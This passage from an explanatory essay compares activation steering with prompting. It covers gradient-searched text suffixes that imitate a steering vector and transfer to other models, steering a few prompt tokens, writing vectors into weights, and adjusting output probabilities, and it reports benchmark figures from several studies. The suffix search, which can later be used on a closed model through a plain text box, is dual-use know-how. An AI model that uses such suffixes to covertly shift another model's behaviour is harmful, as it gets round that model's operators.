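The suffixes transferred well to models of similar or smaller size and less well to larger ones. They were mostly gibberish. In another version, Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, then let the search continue. The resulting suffix from the small Gemma worked on 96.7% of new questions. It worked on all 30 when Akar gave it to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, where the gibberish had almost always failed.

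The rewriting helped even though the final activations were hardly any closer to the target. The readable suffixes may have contained words that acted as a request for German. That would explain the transfer to a larger model, but it would also mean that the text worked as an ordinary prompt rather than by imitating the vector.

### How both results can be true

The thesis needs only similar activations, whereas the theorem concerns identical ones. In the small example used earlier, steering moved the activation (2, 2) to (3.5, 1.5). If "Hello" has the fixed vector (1, 0) and "Hey" has (0, 1), the steered model chooses "Hello" with a probability of 88%. A prompt that produced (3.4, 1.6) would not match the steered activation exactly, but the probability of "Hello" would still be 86%. Similarly, in Akar's searches, the distance to the target fell quickly at first, levelled off after about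 100 steps and never reached zero, but the models still answered in German. Akar also compared activations only at the markers, while Mishra and colleagues looked for a match along the whole prompt.

Finding the suffix required more access than making the vector, because the search needs gradients through the model at every step. Using the suffix then requires only a text box. For a closed model, someone would have to find the suffix on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers. The thesis tested transfer only between open models of the same family. The user also can't adjust the strength, because each suffix imitates the vector at one strength.

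German is an easy case, since anyone can ask for an answer in German. Turner and colleagues' argument for steering concerns behaviour that people can't find a prompt for. A harder test would take a vector that works where the best available prompts fail and search for text that has the same effect. If the search succeeded, white-box access would be needed to discover some kinds of control but not to use them.

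### Needing less access

The other methods all require something beyond a text box at some stage, but not always while the model is answering:

| Method | Access needed to prepare it | Access needed for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text suffix | Gradients and activations from a similar model | Text input |
| Steering a few prompt tokens | Gradients | Change activations while the model reads the prompt |
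| Steering the last prompt token | Read activations | Change one token's activation, once |
| Vector written into the weights | Read activations and edit the weights | Text input |
| Changing output probabilities | None | Next-token probabilities and control over the choice of token |

### Steering a few tokens of the prompt

Adding a vector to a few prompt tokens changes the keys and values that the model stores for them, and every later token can attend to the changed ones. The software doesn't have to intervene again during the answer, so engines could keep using the same fast recorded operations to generate text.

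Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, steer only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They train the steering strength together with the direction, so nobody has to search for a strength afterwards. The training is delicate, because if the strength learns much faster or slower than the direction, one of the two does nearly all the work. They derived starting sizes and learning rates that keep the two in balance as models get wider. With the preference objective from RePS, their *AXBENCH* scores were:

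| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

On all three models, steering four tokens worked better than steering every token, and on two of them it also worked better than prompting. The lead over prompting on Qwen is small and comes from 100 concepts instead of the usual 500. But this method did not involve choosing from 14 strengths for each concept, so the comparison with prompting is fairer than most.

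The larger benefit is in what the model can still do. Bao and colleagues had the models take short tests of general knowledge and school arithmetic while steering them towards unrelated concepts. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the results were:

| Method | General knowledge | Arithmetic | *AXBENCH* score on the arithmetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Prompting | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.47 |
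| Vector at every token | 39.2% | 6.9% | 0.90 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 59.2% | 79.2% | 1.08 |

Applying a steering vector at every token almost eliminated the model's ability to do arithmetic, while steering four tokens lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points. Prompting lowered accuracy less than either and had the highest steering score.

Steering only four tokens did poorly on the small Gemma models with the arithmetic prompts, which were around 1,000 tokens long. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.75 for steering every token and 1.33 for prompting. The effect of steering so few tokens apparently weakens in a long prompt unless the model is large or capable enough to make use of it.

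Steering fewer tokens also makes the steering less resistant to users. When Bao and colleagues added instructions to suppress the concept, prompting was the least resistant method and full-strength vectors at every token were the most resistant. Steering four tokens offered a better balance between resistance and the model's ability, but an operator who cares mostly about resistance would still steer every token.

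### Steering one token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, go further and change the activation of only the last prompt token, or of that token and the next four. They reason that a prompt also acts only once, at the beginning, and ask when changing an existing token's activation can replace adding a new token.

An attention head averages the values of earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and all the other tokens together have weight 4 and value 1. Adding one instruction token with weight 3 and value 6 makes the head's output

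$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 + 3 \times 6}{1 + 4 + 3} = \frac{24}{8} = 3$$

Without the instruction, steering could give the question's last token the combined weight of the two tokens, 4, and their average value, 5. The output would be the same:

$$\frac{4 \times 5 + 4 \times 1}{4 + 4} = \frac{24}{8} = 3$$

Zhu and Zhu proved that a suitable vector exists whenever the weight a token receives can be changed without changing the token's value. The match is exact for one head in one layer and one later token. Other later tokens assign different weights, and the error can grow as they differ more from that token. On OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, the error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens replaced.

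This theorem doesn't contradict the one from Mishra and colleagues, which is about going from a vector to a prompt. This theorem starts with a prompt and finds a vector that imitates part of the prompt's effect. Going the other way is harder because vectors can take any value, while the number of prompts is limited.

The practical tests used Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving that answer as plain text. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and lowered the models' scores on ability tests less. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering had a stronger effect than prompting on refusal and plain-text answers.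 Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

In the two formatting tasks, the steering ended before the model began reasoning, yet it still influenced how the model presented its final answer. The experiments don't show how. The steering may have a lasting effect through the stored keys and values, or it may change the first words of the answer, which then influence the rest. For example, a reply that begins with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal without further steering.

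The two studies disagree about which vectors are suitable. Bao and colleagues argue that an ordinary vector, including a difference of means, can't simply be applied to only a few prompt tokens, because the best direction for that job is different and someone still has to choose a strength. Zhu and Zhu used differences of means and chose a strength by trying four values from 0.01 to 10. Their targets were also broad tendencies such as politeness, many of which the models already show. Getting a model to mention an arbitrary subject in every answer, as *AXBENCH* requires, probably takes a more specific change to the activations, so training may matter more there.

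The best reason to expect steering to last through a long conversation is that the software keeps adding the vector. The lighter intervention changes only one early token, so its effect could fade as a system prompt's does. The software could instead steer the last token of each new user message, but neither study tested conversations of that kind.

### Writing the vector into the weights

An operator can also make a steering vector permanent. The MLP in each layer adds the vectors of its neurons to the residual stream $x$, and in some designs it also adds a fixed list of numbers called a bias, $b$. Steering just after this step gives

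$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_n a_n w_n + b + \alpha v$$

which is the same as replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha v$. Where a model has no bias, the operator can add one. Li and colleagues did something equivalent with their truthfulness vectors in 2023.

The edited model computes exactly what the steered one would. It runs at full speed without any steering software, and users can reach it through a text interface. But someone with access to the weights has to make the edit, which then applies to every user and every token. An operator who wants two steering strengths needs two copies of the model, or at least of the edited part.

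GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which left the small model less likely to get stuck in loops. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to work without gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues called this editing weights "natively", and predicted that language models would soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about their weights.

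Wang and colleagues showed that the edit amounts to activation steering. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the steps. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version of it that goes round in circles. It ran them through Qwen and used the difference of means as a loop direction $u$. It then changed the output vectors of certain neurons in two layers:

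$$w_n \leftarrow w_n - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_n)\,u$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of the neuron's output that lies along $u$, as directional ablation would. Astra used $\alpha = 6$, which reverses it. A neuron that used to push the model by 0.5 towards looping now pushes it by 2.5 the other way. In total, the edit adds

$$-\alpha \Big( \sum_n a_n\,(u \cdot w_n) \Big)\, u$$

to the stream, where the sum covers only the edited neurons. The direction is always $u$, but the strength depends on how active those neurons are at each token. A constant bias would push just as hard when the model was reasoning well.

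Astra's trials on practice problems support this account. The unedited model solved about 9% of them. Removing the loop direction from all the neurons in the two layers raised this to 33%, and reversing it in the 64 neurons per layer that contributed most to looping raised it to 55%. Using a random direction instead gave 12.5%. Barry later replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the neurons and strengths with a standard optimisation method that took minutes. This method matched Astra's results while changing an eighth as many weights.

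According to Wang and colleagues, building the direction from short invented texts, as Astra did, works substantially better than building it from Qwen's own output. Barry's results point the same way, but the difference is small. On MATH-500, the optimised edit scored 51.7% with Astra's direction and 47.8% with a direction built from Qwen's own output. On an instruction-following test, the direction from Qwen's output did slightly better.

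Astra edited Qwen's weights by writing and running Python programs, much as a human researcher would. As honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, it didn't do this by looking at the weights alone. Astra therefore needed full white-box access to Qwen, to run it, read its activations and change its weights.

Turning off Qwen's long "thinking" mode gives much the same gain as the edit, with no access to the model's internals. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited Qwen scores between 44% and 52% on the same problems with this mode off, which is the default. The edit is useful to someone who needs the thinking mode, but the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% is a poor measure of what steering can add. Steering Qwen away from loops let it use an ability it already had. Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters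 seldom loops, so Astra's edit had little to fix, and the score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Weight edits can also start from training instead of activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting the second copy's weight changes from the first's. Adding the difference to the original weights strengthens the behaviour and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. The method has been applied to sycophancy. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights, but those customers couldn't do the subtraction.

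### Changing only the output probabilities

The least intrusive methods change only the model's probabilities for the next token. They can exactly reproduce the effect of steering at the last layer. Adding $\alpha v$ there, as in the example with "queen" and "king", adds a fixed number, $\alpha\, v \cdot \gamma_y$, to the score of each possible token $y$. Someone who could add these numbers to the scores directly would get the same output without changing any activations, although calculating them from $v$ requires the model's output vectors. A person could also choose the numbers by hand, for example to raise the score of "Hello" and lower the score of "Hey".

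However, steering at the last layer is weak, as Subramani and colleagues found with GPT-2, because no later layers can process the change. A fixed list of favoured words can't specify which word should come first or when to stop using one.

A more flexible method runs the model twice at every step, once with an instruction $p$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log P_\beta(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \beta \big[ \log P(y \mid p, x) - \log P(y \mid x) \big] + \text{constant}$$

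Setting $\beta$ to 0 ignores the instruction, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prompting. Suppose the model must begin with "Hello" or "Hey", and the instruction to be formal raises the probability of "Hello" from 10% to 50%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability is 25%, and with $\beta = 2$ it is 90%. The operator can vary $\beta$ continuously, much like steering strength, and the adjustment changes with the context because the model recalculates it for every token.

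Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation. The method also needs the probabilities of all the tokens that might come next, but commercial interfaces that show probabilities usually give only a few of the most likely, so it can't raise the probability of a formal word that isn't among them. The method can only exaggerate what an instruction already does. If no instruction brings out a behaviour, the two runs give nearly the same probabilities and there is almost nothing to amplify.
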